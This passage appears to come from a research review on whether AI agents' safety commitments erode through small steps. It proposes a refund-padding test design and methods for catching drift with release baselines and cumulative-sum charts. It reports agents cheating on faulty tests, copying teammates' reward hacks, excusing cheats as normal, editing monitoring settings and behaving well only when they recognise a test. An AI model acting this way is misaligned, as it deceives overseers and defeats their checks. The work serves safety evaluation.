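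Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, found a simpler kind of consistency in requests about computer security that might or might not be legitimate. Eight models complied with 75.3% of these requests when asked directly, 81.0% when the conversation appeared to show that they had already accepted the same request, and 57.8% when it appeared to show that they had refused it. The researchers wrote these earlier replies, so the models were influenced by decisions they had not made.

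On a broader set of requests, working through the task in stages beforehand reduced compliance from 74.2% to 57.2%. A gradual approach evidently doesn't always make a model more permissive, although attackers can wear down some models' refusals by escalating over several turns.

### Copying a teammate who cheats

An agent may also follow someone else's decision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments using programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, each agent could read a file of its teammates' submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

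When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked in teams, 94% of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Approval was part of the reason, since in another experiment a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated more when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in the instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

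Showing agents a cheat could still do harm even if it had been rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat still contains a method that makes the faulty test pass. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, varied what a teammate said about its own work. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth member controlled by the researchers. Each agent had a different task, so it couldn't copy a solution, and each task had a test that contradicted the instructions. The fourth member either admitted to cheating and added that everyone did it, reported that it had left the faulty test failing, or stayed silent. Cheating rates were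 66.2% after the admission, 55.7% after the honest report and 62.9% after silence.

Only 14 more agents cheated after the teammate's admission than with a silent teammate, out of 420 in each group, because the admission hardly affected most of the seven models. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and submitted its work without reading the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, cheated in 78.3% of cases with a silent teammate, 98.3% after the admission and 45.0% after the honest report. Based on the logs, a teammate seems to have mattered mainly when an agent hadn't yet decided what to do.

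Agents that cheated were also more likely to excuse it as normal practice after the admission (13.7%) than after silence (3.4%). This resembles the moral disengagement found in studies of people, although an agent can repeat a justification without having felt guilt.

The two studies agree that Anthropic's newest Opus model resisted a teammate's example, but not every Claude model is resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents examples of code from a teammate that had learned to trick its evaluator. After three examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 51.5% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%.

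### A slope or a jump

If wrongdoing grew by degrees, each further example should make it more frequent. The table compares the effect of one example with that of several. The first three rows show how often agents cheated in Vaid's experiment after up to three accepted cheats. The other rows show how often guards released the restricted item in Tian's experiment after up to four look-alikes.

| Model | No example | One example | Three or four examples |
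|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 6.2% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 34.4% | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

In Vaid's three models, the first example accounted for 80% to 93% of the total rise. In a larger set of comparisons by Tian and colleagues, going from one look-alike to four changed the violation rate by less than five percentage points. Both results look like a jump followed by a plateau, although Luna had little room to rise after the first example.

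Some models do respond more gradually. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave models a history containing up to three harmful actions and told them to stay consistent with it. Two Qwen models changed gradually, while some models switched to harmful choices after one such action and others only after two. Without that instruction, several leading models never continued the harm. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the older Qwen3-235B used the evaluator trick in 9.2% of submissions after three examples, 25.2% after five and 40.9% after ten.

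In the experiments on people, a slope meant that the wrongdoing itself became more serious. A rising rate after more examples doesn't show that. Vaid's agents saw more cheats of the same kind, and Tian's guards saw more correct releases. Neither experiment tested whether an agent that had committed one violation would then commit a worse one.

### Order, imitation and lasting change

None of these experiments establishes a path effect, because none gave two groups the same material in different orders. Tian's comes closest. A look-alike can influence the decision on the restricted item only if it appears earlier in the list, so moving it to the end should lower Nemotron-3.5's violation rate from 52.9% to about 5.5%. The order would then determine whether the violation happens. It might not affect how the guard behaves afterwards, which would have to be tested after the guard had seen both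 items.

Imitation has better support. When Tian and colleagues edited a guard's earlier action, its later action changed to match, which is direct evidence that the guard copies its own behavior. In experiments by Vaid, Ozer and Hu, agents also followed a teammate, and in Vaid's, approval added to the effect. Imitation doesn't explain why Opus 5 agreed to Jordan's requests after first refusing.

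There is less evidence that any of this lasts beyond a session. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

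Those notes carried over much less than the ones in *The Memory Trap*, where notes turned one-time permissions into general rules. An agent's notes may therefore matter more than its past actions. A system that stores the decisions themselves could be more vulnerable. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that changing the recorded outcomes of three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised a DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues also found that a cheat could survive in code passed from agent to agent after the agent that introduced it had left, although honest solutions generally diluted it on easier tasks.

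In the approval study, the researchers set the recorded outcomes, and in Hu's study, the cheat began with an agent trained to use it. In the missing experiment, an agent would make an ordinary decision, save its own record of it, and face a restricted request in a later session. A copy whose history differed only in that decision would face the same request. For systems that update their weights, researchers would also have to train each copy on its own sessions and then test it with the history removed. If the copies still behaved differently, the earlier decision would have changed the model itself.

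## Designing a test that compares small steps with one large step

A history of small steps and a history with one large step differ in more than order. In the jar experiment, for instance, people in the gradual arm had also seen many more false figures by the final test. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by changing a single item in an otherwise identical list. But comparing small steps with one large step means changing most of the history, so the experimenter needs extra groups to find out which changes mattered.

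The design below uses a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. The agent can look up receipts, pay refunds and write to a log.

### Writing the commitment as a rule

The test starts with one commitment, written as a rule that a program can check against the agent's records. Here the rule is that the agent never pays more than the price on the receipt unless a manager's approval is on file. Each payment that breaks this rule counts as a violation, and what the agent tells the customer doesn't affect the score.

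A rule about refusing would be less useful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models for both compliance and harmful answers. Compliance was generally higher, because models often gave a safe answer that wasn't a refusal. Similarly, an agent that receives a padded request and pays the correct amount has kept its commitment without refusing.

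The rule should also leave little to interpretation. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that edit office files, and counted a failure only if a file ended up in an unsafe state specified beforehand. Even so, 278 of its 1,403 outcomes were too ambiguous to classify, and these were counted as non-failures. For one model, Devstral 2512, the published failure rate is 50.6%, but it would be 92.9% if all its ambiguous outcomes were counted as failures.

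An agent that never pays refunds would follow the rule perfectly, so the experimenter also needs to count the legitimate refunds it pays. In one of the software setups that Bisconti and colleagues tried, GPT-5.3 Codex made unsafe edits in only 3.8% of cases, but it rarely made the harmless edits either.

### Building the harm ladder

A harm ladder is a set of cases that runs from harmless to clearly forbidden. This one is for a customer who returns headphones with a receipt for $39.60:

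| Rung | What the agent does | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refunds the price on the receipt | $39.60 |
| 1 | Rounds up to a whole dollar | $40 |
| 2 | Adds a little for the customer's trouble | $45 |
| 3 | Adds a delivery charge the customer never paid | $60 |
| 4 | Refunds three pairs when the customer bought one | $118.80 |
| 5 | Pays ten times the price and logs a false reason | $396 |

Each rung needs many such cases, with different goods, customers and excuses. Some are held out of the learning material to form the probe set.

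The experimenter shouldn't decide the order alone. People who don't know the purpose of the study can look at two cases at a time and say which is worse. Their answers also indicate how far apart the rungs are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, the distance between two cases is

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of raters who call the second case worse. If 60% do so, the distance is 0.41. If 95% do, it is 2.94, or about seven times as large. Rungs that raters can't tell apart should be merged, and a very wide gap needs another rung in between.

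Low-stakes harms are preferable because the agent learns from examples of the more harmful steps. If the test erodes the agent's safety commitments, the agent will willingly do what those examples show, and it's better for it to pad refunds than to help with weapons. However, developers may have trained refusals of serious harm more thoroughly, so the results may not apply to those refusals.

### The four arms

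Every arm starts from a copy of the released agent and goes through 60 updates. Each update is an episode the agent learns from, such as a customer's request, payment and thanks.

| Arm | First 50 updates | Last 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | Rung 0 | Rung 0 |
| Abrupt | Rung 0 | Rung 5 |
| Gradual | Ten from each of rungs 0 to 4, in rising order | Rung 5 |
| Shuffled | The gradual arm's 50 episodes, in random order | Rung 5 |

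The experimenter then switches learning off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend for measurements of this kind, and gives every copy the same unseen requests from rung 5. The main measure is top-rung acceptance, the share of these requests that each copy pays.

Let H, A, G and S stand for top-rung acceptance in the harmless, abrupt, gradual and shuffled arms. The abrupt and shuffled arms end on the same severe material, but only the shuffled arm has seen the milder harms. The shuffled and gradual arms have seen exactly the same episodes in a different order. Therefore

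exposure effect = S − A

path effect = G − S.

Together they make up the difference that a simple comparison of gradual and abrupt would find:

G − A = (S − A) + (G − S).

As an invented example, suppose top-rung acceptance is 2% in the harmless arm, 11% in the abrupt arm, 19% in the gradual arm and 18% in the shuffled arm.

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt minus harmless | 11 − 2 = 9 | The severe material |
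| Shuffled minus abrupt | 18 − 11 = 7 | Exposure to the milder harms |
| Gradual minus shuffled | 19 − 18 = 1 | The rising order |
| Gradual minus abrupt | 19 − 11 = 8 | Exposure and order together |

Exposure accounts for 7 of the 8 points of difference between the gradual and abrupt arms. Someone who ran only those two arms might attribute the whole difference to a slippery slope. An overseer of this agent should worry much more about how much padding the agent is exposed to than about whether the padding grows slowly.

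A study with only the gradual and abrupt arms can't show whether the path effect is positive or negative. If the shuffled arm had ended at 27%, the exposure effect would be 16 points and the path effect −8. The rising order would then have protected the agent, even though the gradual arm ended 8 points above the abrupt one.

There is good reason to expect an exposure effect when agents learn through their weights. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) added harmful examples to ordinary training data and found that more examples led to more harmful answers, until the rate levelled off at a high level. With 1,500 harmful examples, every model tested gave harmful answers more than half the time.

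Harmless training also weakens some models' refusals, so the harmless arm can change too. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained only on examples that were appropriate in their own setting applied the same behaviour where it was inappropriate. On questions about privacy, misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The experimenter should therefore also test the agent as released and compare the harmless arm with that baseline.

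If the harmless arm does get worse, a further control that trains the model on its own answers to the training questions can help explain why. This keeps the process of updating but removes most of the new content. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used this method and found that safety fell only slightly, much less than after training on the original answers, so the damage in that study came mainly from the new content.

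### The closest published comparisons

Searches of preprints turned up no study that has run all four arms on a language model, though one may exist elsewhere.

*Boiling the Frog* comes closest to this comparison for learning within a session. In its 157 scenarios, a simulated colleague usually asks an agent for harmless edits before asking for a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a software release policy. Some scenarios escalate gradually ("slow-boil") and others change direction suddenly ("sudden-pivot"). GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 72% of the slow-boil scenarios, compared with 23.1% of all risky scenarios. Seed 2.0 Lite failed in 87.2% overall but only 50% of the sudden pivots. Bisconti and colleagues consider these results support for the idea that gradual escalation erodes agents' resistance to dangerous requests.

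But the slow and sudden groups contain different scenarios with different dangerous requests, and each model went through each scenario only once. The requests in the slow group may have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

Bisconti and colleagues also found that dangerous requests succeeded less often in the first turn than after several turns of harmless work. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found the opposite when they gave agents the same 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 harmless tasks. All seven models became safer after more harmless tasks. The share of safe outcomes rose from 5.7% to 57.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 82.9% to 91.8% in the safest model. Sun and colleagues' result is better evidence of how a harmless history affects safety, because the harmful requests stayed the same. Pressure or escalation before the request could still make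 agents less safe.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* tests how the order of training affects changes to a model's weights. It reports that safety text protects refusals only when it comes last, based on models trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. During later training, refusals on three sets of harmful requests fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text had come last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it had come first. This is a path effect, but neither order was a series of increasingly harmful steps.

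Changing the order of training tasks can raise or lower harmful compliance, depending on the training method. Bach and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on four harmless tasks in a row. Moving the last task to second place raised final harmful compliance from 7.8% to 15.5%. With a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks, the same move lowered it from 15.5% to 12.8%.

### Keeping the arms equal

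The experimenter has to keep different things equal for each kind of learning:

| Kind of learning | One update | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | One episode in a long conversation | Turns, tokens, tools, position of the final test |
| Memory-based | One session, after which the agent saves a lesson | Sessions, tokens, memory size, number of memories retrieved |
| Weight-based | One optimiser step, meaning one adjustment of the weights | Examples, tokens, optimiser steps, learning rate |

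In an in-context test, the abrupt arm should include some harmless history before the severe material. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a single harmless task beforehand raised the share of safe outcomes from 5.7% to 38.8%. Without such a history, the abrupt arm could look dangerous just because its conversation was short, and the gradual route would look safer by comparison.

The experimenter must also decide whether to script the agent's earlier replies or let the agent write them. Scripted replies guarantee that the gradual and shuffled arms contain the same episodes. Live replies are more realistic, but the two arms no longer have identical content, because one copy may refuse at rung 2 where another makes a payment. It is sensible to use scripts for the main comparison and live replies for a second one. The live comparison should count every copy in the arm it started in,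 including those that refused, for the same reason that the bribery studies had to account for people who dropped out.

In a memory-based test, the order of the notes may have no way to affect behaviour. If the agent looks up notes only by how closely they match the task, the same notes will give the same results in any order. A path effect requires the agent to write different notes because of what it has already stored, favour recent notes, or delete old ones when the store is full. The experimenter can tell these causes apart by editing the stores. If giving the gradual arm's notes random dates removes the path effect, recency was the cause. If the effect remains when the test copy sees all the notes at once in random order, the agent must have written or kept different notes.

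In weight-based tests, moving an example to a different place in the sequence can also change how much it affects the weights, because training programs often lower the learning rate (the step size η in the earlier formula) as training proceeds. If the rate fell in a straight line to zero over 60 updates, its average over the last ten would be about a tenth of its average over the first ten. Keeping the learning rate constant avoids this problem.

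*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for systems that plan a car's route, shows how easily training runs can differ in more than the order of their data. It compared training on seven groups of driving data in sequence with training on all of them shuffled together. Both versions processed about 8.3 million examples, but the sequential one took 32,420 steps and the shuffled one took 32,340, and they followed different learning-rate schedules. The paper therefore doesn't treat the shuffled runs as a control for the effect of order.

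Small mismatches can matter when the path effect is small. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reran their unprotected training with 1,032 updates per task instead of 936 and grouped the examples differently. Average harmful compliance changed by up to 3.3 points. That was minor compared with the effects they were studying, but three times the path effect in the invented example.

The experimenter should also record the order in which the model actually saw the examples. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, compared several ways of ordering safety training data and found no clear benefit from any of them. But their training software reshuffled the data by default, so the models may never have seen the intended orders. In a four-arm test, the same default would turn the gradual arm into a second shuffled arm and produce a path effect near zero.

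### Testing the agent as actor and as reviewer

An agent that won't pad a refund itself may still approve one that another agent has padded. The final test should therefore have two versions, one in which the agent handles the customer's request and one in which it reviews another agent's log. The reviewer can approve the refund, reject it or report it to a manager. Both versions should use the same cases, mixed with legitimate refunds so that a reviewer that rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

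The agent can also learn either by paying refunds itself or by watching another agent's refunds grow. Training it in one role and testing it in the other would show whether tolerance for padded refunds spreads between roles. Without this test, a company might replace an agent that has started to pad refunds but keep a reviewer that has learned from the same records.

Reviewers can fail because they miss the padding or because they tolerate it. Asking the reviewer, before it decides, how much the shop owes the customer can distinguish the two. If it answers $39.60 and approves $396, it has noticed the difference and let it pass. If it answers $396, it has misread the case. Gino and Bazerman asked their approvers for their own estimates for a similar reason, but those approvers were judging a photograph of pennies, which doesn't give a definite answer as a receipt does.

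### Counting runs and registering predictions

In the weight-based version, each independently trained copy counts as one observation. Asking a copy 1,000 questions measures that copy precisely but gives little information about how another copy would behave after the same training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on the same data with three random seeds. Harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. With only one copy per arm, an 8-point difference between arms could easily be due to chance.

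A few runs are even less reliable when results are all-or-nothing. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples shown. When both tasks were evenly mixed throughout training, only 22 of 100 networks learned to handle new strings. Someone who trained three of these networks would have seen no successes almost half the time (0.78³ = 0.47).

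Each set of four arms should have its own seed and selection of cases, shared across the arms to make the comparisons less noisy. The shuffled arm should also get a new random order in each set, because a single fixed shuffle would only compare the rising order with one other order. In-context runs take much less compute, since each needs only a new session. The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary, which a pilot can measure.

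Before collecting data, the experimenter should publish the rule, the formulas and the planned analysis, with predictions for a path effect in either direction. Tian and colleagues fixed their confirmatory tests beforehand in a time-stamped record. Without such a record, an experimenter could easily describe a positive path effect as normalisation and a negative one as learned caution, and claim success either way.

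Small steps could plausibly erode safety commitments either more or less than one large step. Jordan cites jailbreaks that escalate from innocent to harmful requests and succeed 84% to 94% of the time. The bribery experiments found the opposite in people, who had more chances to stop on the gradual route. Human behaviour can't settle the question for AI systems, however. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested language models for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan because of what one has already invested. Over 6,500 trials, models did not consistently show it under conditions that reliably produce it in people. But when the researchers added pressure from an organisation and a personal stake in the plan, the models escalated strongly in more than 97% of trials.

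### How the test can mislead

The steps may be uneven in ways that raters can't see, because a case that looks worse doesn't necessarily change a model more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned models on wrong advice about subjects such as health and law. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Human judgement still has some use, since Zhang and colleagues found that the chemistry answers people had voted down most did more damage than others. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training examples differ so much in their influence that sorting them into benign and malign is too simple.

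If one rung causes most of the erosion, the gradual arm contains a large step of its own. The agent's acceptance at the top rung will jump after the updates for that rung and barely change after the others. A jump can also come from the agent rather than the rung, so the experimenter should run a pilot that trains a separate copy of the agent on each rung alone. The experimenter should then split any rung that erodes the commitments far more than its neighbours into smaller steps.

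The final cases may also be too close to the learning material. An agent that has seen ten false refunds for headphones might pay an eleventh from habit, with no wider change in its commitment. The final cases should therefore include near ones, such as padded refunds for other goods, and far ones, such as signing off a delivery van whose brakes nobody has checked. If the agent accepts many near cases but few far ones, it has learned a narrow habit.

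A system that accepts few far cases may still have been damaged. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed with harmless examples. The models seemed fine on standard questions but gave more misaligned answers when asked to explain something to a complete beginner, a request that resembled the training material. In the test, the shuffled arm mixes harmless and harmful episodes, while the gradual arm keeps them apart. If mixing hides the damage, the shuffled arm will look safer than it is and the path effect will look too large. Half of the far cases should therefore contain some cue from the learning material, such as the shop's name or the layout of its forms.

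An agent that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. Signs of this include mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning, and accepting artificial-looking cases less often than equally bad ones copied from realistic logs. If agents in every arm recognise the test equally often, the differences between arms will probably shrink. A more serious problem arises if a steady rise from $40 to $396 makes agents in the gradual arm more suspicious than those in the shuffled arm, since that alone could make the measured path effect negative. Mixing the learning episodes into ordinary work, equally in every arm, makes the pattern harder to notice.

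The effect of recency is harder to remove. The three harmful arms share their last ten updates, but just before those, the gradual arm has had ten episodes from rung 4, while the shuffled arm has had a mixture. A difference between these two arms may therefore reflect only their late updates. Researchers can check this by giving every arm the same block of harmless updates after the first test and then testing again. If the difference disappears, it was temporary. Both tests are necessary because in *Similar Models Learn Differently* the effect of the earlier order appeared during later training.

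The gradual arm also groups similar episodes together, which the shuffled arm does not. Bruijns and colleagues found that networks did better when one task dominated early training than when both tasks were evenly mixed, although the total amount of each task also differed. If a path effect appears, a further arm should keep the five blocks intact but randomize their order. Only one of the 120 possible orders rises all the way. If this arm ends up close to the gradual arm, the grouping mattered more than the rising order.

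### Containing the degraded copies

Most of the copies in this experiment will be less safe than the released agent. They may also be worse in ways the ladder doesn't cover, because training on narrow misconduct sometimes causes misbehaviour elsewhere. The experimenter should run a broader safety test on each copy before letting anyone else use it, and stop a run early if the agent starts to accept harms well beyond padded refunds.

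Bisconti and colleagues ran every scenario in a new, isolated container without network access. The agent could only list, read and write files in one folder, and the original files stayed unchanged outside it. A refund test can use the same setup with a fake payment tool and invented customers. The agent should not have access to the program that scores it or the switch that stops it, because many agents in *Boiling the Frog* edited approval rules and monitoring settings when a user asked them to.

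The learned material also needs to be contained. An adapter trained on rung 5 would weaken any compatible copy of the base model, and a memory file can damage another agent as soon as someone copies it over. Adapters, full checkpoints and memory stores should therefore stay in restricted storage, labelled by experimental arm, and nobody should merge them into a product or reuse the episodes as ordinary training data. After the analysis, the experimenter can delete the degraded copies and keep the logs, the random seeds and the exact order of the episodes, which are enough for someone else to repeat the test.

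## Measuring drift and telling it from noise

The experimenter chooses what the agent learns in a four-arm test, but an agent in daily use learns from whatever its users bring. Its overseer therefore has to test it repeatedly and work out whether a drop in its refusal rate is due to drift or chance. The agent also mustn't learn from the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system under continuous evaluation may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

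### Testing a copy

To take a checkpoint, the overseer pauses learning and copies everything that learning can change, including the weights, any adapters and the memory store. The copy answers the probe set with learning switched off. The overseer saves the answers and deletes the copy, and the original resumes learning without any trace of the test. If the copy can write to its memory during the test, its answer to one probe may influence its answer to the next, so the overseer should reset that memory to its checkpointed state before each probe.

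The timing of checkpoints matters because some losses are temporary. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that neural networks often forget earlier tasks when they start a new one and then partly recover. Someone who tests only at the end of each task misses this dip, but users of a live product would experience it. Refusals can also weaken early. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, harmful compliance rose 9 points in the first 25 training steps and 22 points over all 200. An overseer should therefore take extra checkpoints soon after the agent starts a new kind of work.

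*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing language-model systems, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set makes versions comparable. The fresh set covers new kinds of requests and can reveal that the agent has memorized the permanent set.

### Comparing with the release baseline

The assistant in the earlier example lost a third of its refusals unnoticed because its overseer compared each version only with the last. A much stricter limit can fail in the same way. Suppose a system refuses 98% of harmful requests at release, and every update loses 1% of the previous version's refusal rate, which is the most its overseer allows. After 40 updates, the rate is

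0.98 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.66.

The system now fulfils a third of harmful requests, but no update has failed a check. If the overseer had instead limited the total drop from the release baseline to five points, the sixth update would have failed with a score of 92.3%.

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. It can happen in drug trials when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, measuring the share of sick patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to five points on one measure if it improved the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching the measures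 each time. Every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the current version consistently let the software get worse.

In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A policy of comparing updates only with the first version performed about as badly as approving everything, because it allowed the software to lose its improvements. Their remedy is to compare each update with every version approved so far. For refusals, the overseer should keep the release baseline as a permanent reference and add a new one whenever the developer deliberately improves a commitment. Otherwise, a refusal rate that the developer had raised from 90% to 98% could slide back to 90% unnoticed.

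The overall rate can also stay level while individual answers change. *RADE* measures the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently, for example by answering instead of refusing. If that share is 1% after each of 40 updates, the same few requests may be changing back and forth, or up to 40% of all requests may have changed permanently. Comparing each version's answers with those of the release version would show which has happened.

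### Reviewers and monitors whose standards move

Human reviewers can also forget the baseline. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the process Vaughan described at NASA, because each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Their evidence comes from three accidents, so like Vaughan's it can't show how often the process ends badly. Still, a reviewer who approved version 39 will probably judge version 40 against it. Showing reviewers unlabelled answers from the release version and the current one, side by side, would be an easy precaution.

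Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an automatic monitor calibrated on the released system may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do well, and may miss new kinds of failure. Recalibrating the monitor on recent behaviour could help, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends a moving reference window for long deployments, but a moving reference can hide slow drift. Suppose a monitor compares each version with the average of the previous ten, and the refusal rate falls by one point per update. The current version will always be 5.5 points below that average, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a six-point gap will never raise one, however low the rate gets. An overseer who uses a moving reference to catch sudden changes therefore also needs a fixed reference to catch slow ones.

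The same risk arises when the monitor is a model that learns. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. If the monitor and the agent learn from the same conversations, both may come to treat the same harm as normal.

### How many prompts a test needs

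A refusal rate measured on a sample of requests varies by chance. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the overseer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent prompts per checkpoint. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 98% to 96%, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

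Many safety tests are much smaller. With 200 prompts, a measured rate of 98% has a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 200), or about one point. If a later checkpoint scores 96%, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the fall would be hard to tell from chance. Guo and colleagues compare each version with the release baseline, but with 200 probes they can detect only a large loss of refusals.

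Giving every version of the system the same prompts reduces noise, because only prompts whose answers change add to it. If 3% of answers change from refusal to compliance and 1% change the other way, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the two-point fall. Rewording the same questions to get more prompts helps less than it seems to. Jerry Kaplan, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings and found that similarities between the answers could triple the variance of a comparison. In the worst case, the overseer would need about 3,400 reworded prompts to match 1,140 independent ones.

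Kaplan also tested every model twice to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. On one set of questions, the two results typically differed by about three points, and moving a model to another server could shift its score by a similar amount. With 35 harmful requests, he could reliably detect a fall only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

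A small test that finds no significant fall is weak evidence that refusals are intact. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by rejecting an update unless the data show that it is acceptable, so a small sample leads to rejection. Suppose an update may not lower the refusal rate by more than two percentage points, and both versions refuse 98% of the test prompts. With 200 prompts each, a loss of 2.3 points is still consistent with the data (at the 5% level, one-sided), so the update fails. With 1,140 prompts each, the largest loss consistent with the data is about one point, so the update passes.

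### Repeated tests and cumulative-sum charts

Frequent testing creates false alarms. If nothing changes and the overseer runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Keeping the overall risk near 5% requires stricter tests, which raises the number of prompts needed per checkpoint from 1,140 to about 2,400. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that separate tests can also miss a gradual decline, because each test excludes the weak evidence from earlier ones.

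A cumulative-sum chart adds that evidence up. After each checkpoint, the overseer calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the number of harmful requests the system fulfilled and k is an allowance for normal variation. The total never goes below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. *SafeDream* (2026) uses the same formula to add up weak signs of an attack over the course of a conversation.

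For example, a system that refuses 98% of 200 probes fulfils four of them on average. At 96% it would fulfil eight, so the overseer sets k to six, the midpoint, and h to eight.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests fulfilled | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Minus the allowance | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Running total S | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

A rule that responds only to ten or more failures at a single checkpoint would have missed this decline, but the chart raises an alarm at the sixth checkpoint. If the true rate stays at 98%, these settings give a false alarm about once in 2,000 checkpoints. If it drops to 96%, they detect the drop after four or five checkpoints on average. For a product that updates every five hours, the chart would give one false alarm in about 14 months, while testing each checkpoint separately at the 5% level would give one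 every four days.

These figures assume that the overseer knows the release baseline exactly. If the true rate had always been 97%, the system would fulfil six requests per checkpoint instead of four, and the chart would raise a false alarm roughly every 20 checkpoints. The released version is frozen, so the overseer can test it as often as needed to measure the baseline precisely before starting the chart.

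*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes these charts for AI systems that keep changing. It cites a classical theorem that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for a given tolerance of false alarms. The theorem applies when false alarms are very rare and the overseer knows how the measurements behave before and after the change. Overseers of a learning agent seldom know this. Small changes also take much longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses such charts to detect when AI services get worse, reports that the delay grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the drop, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

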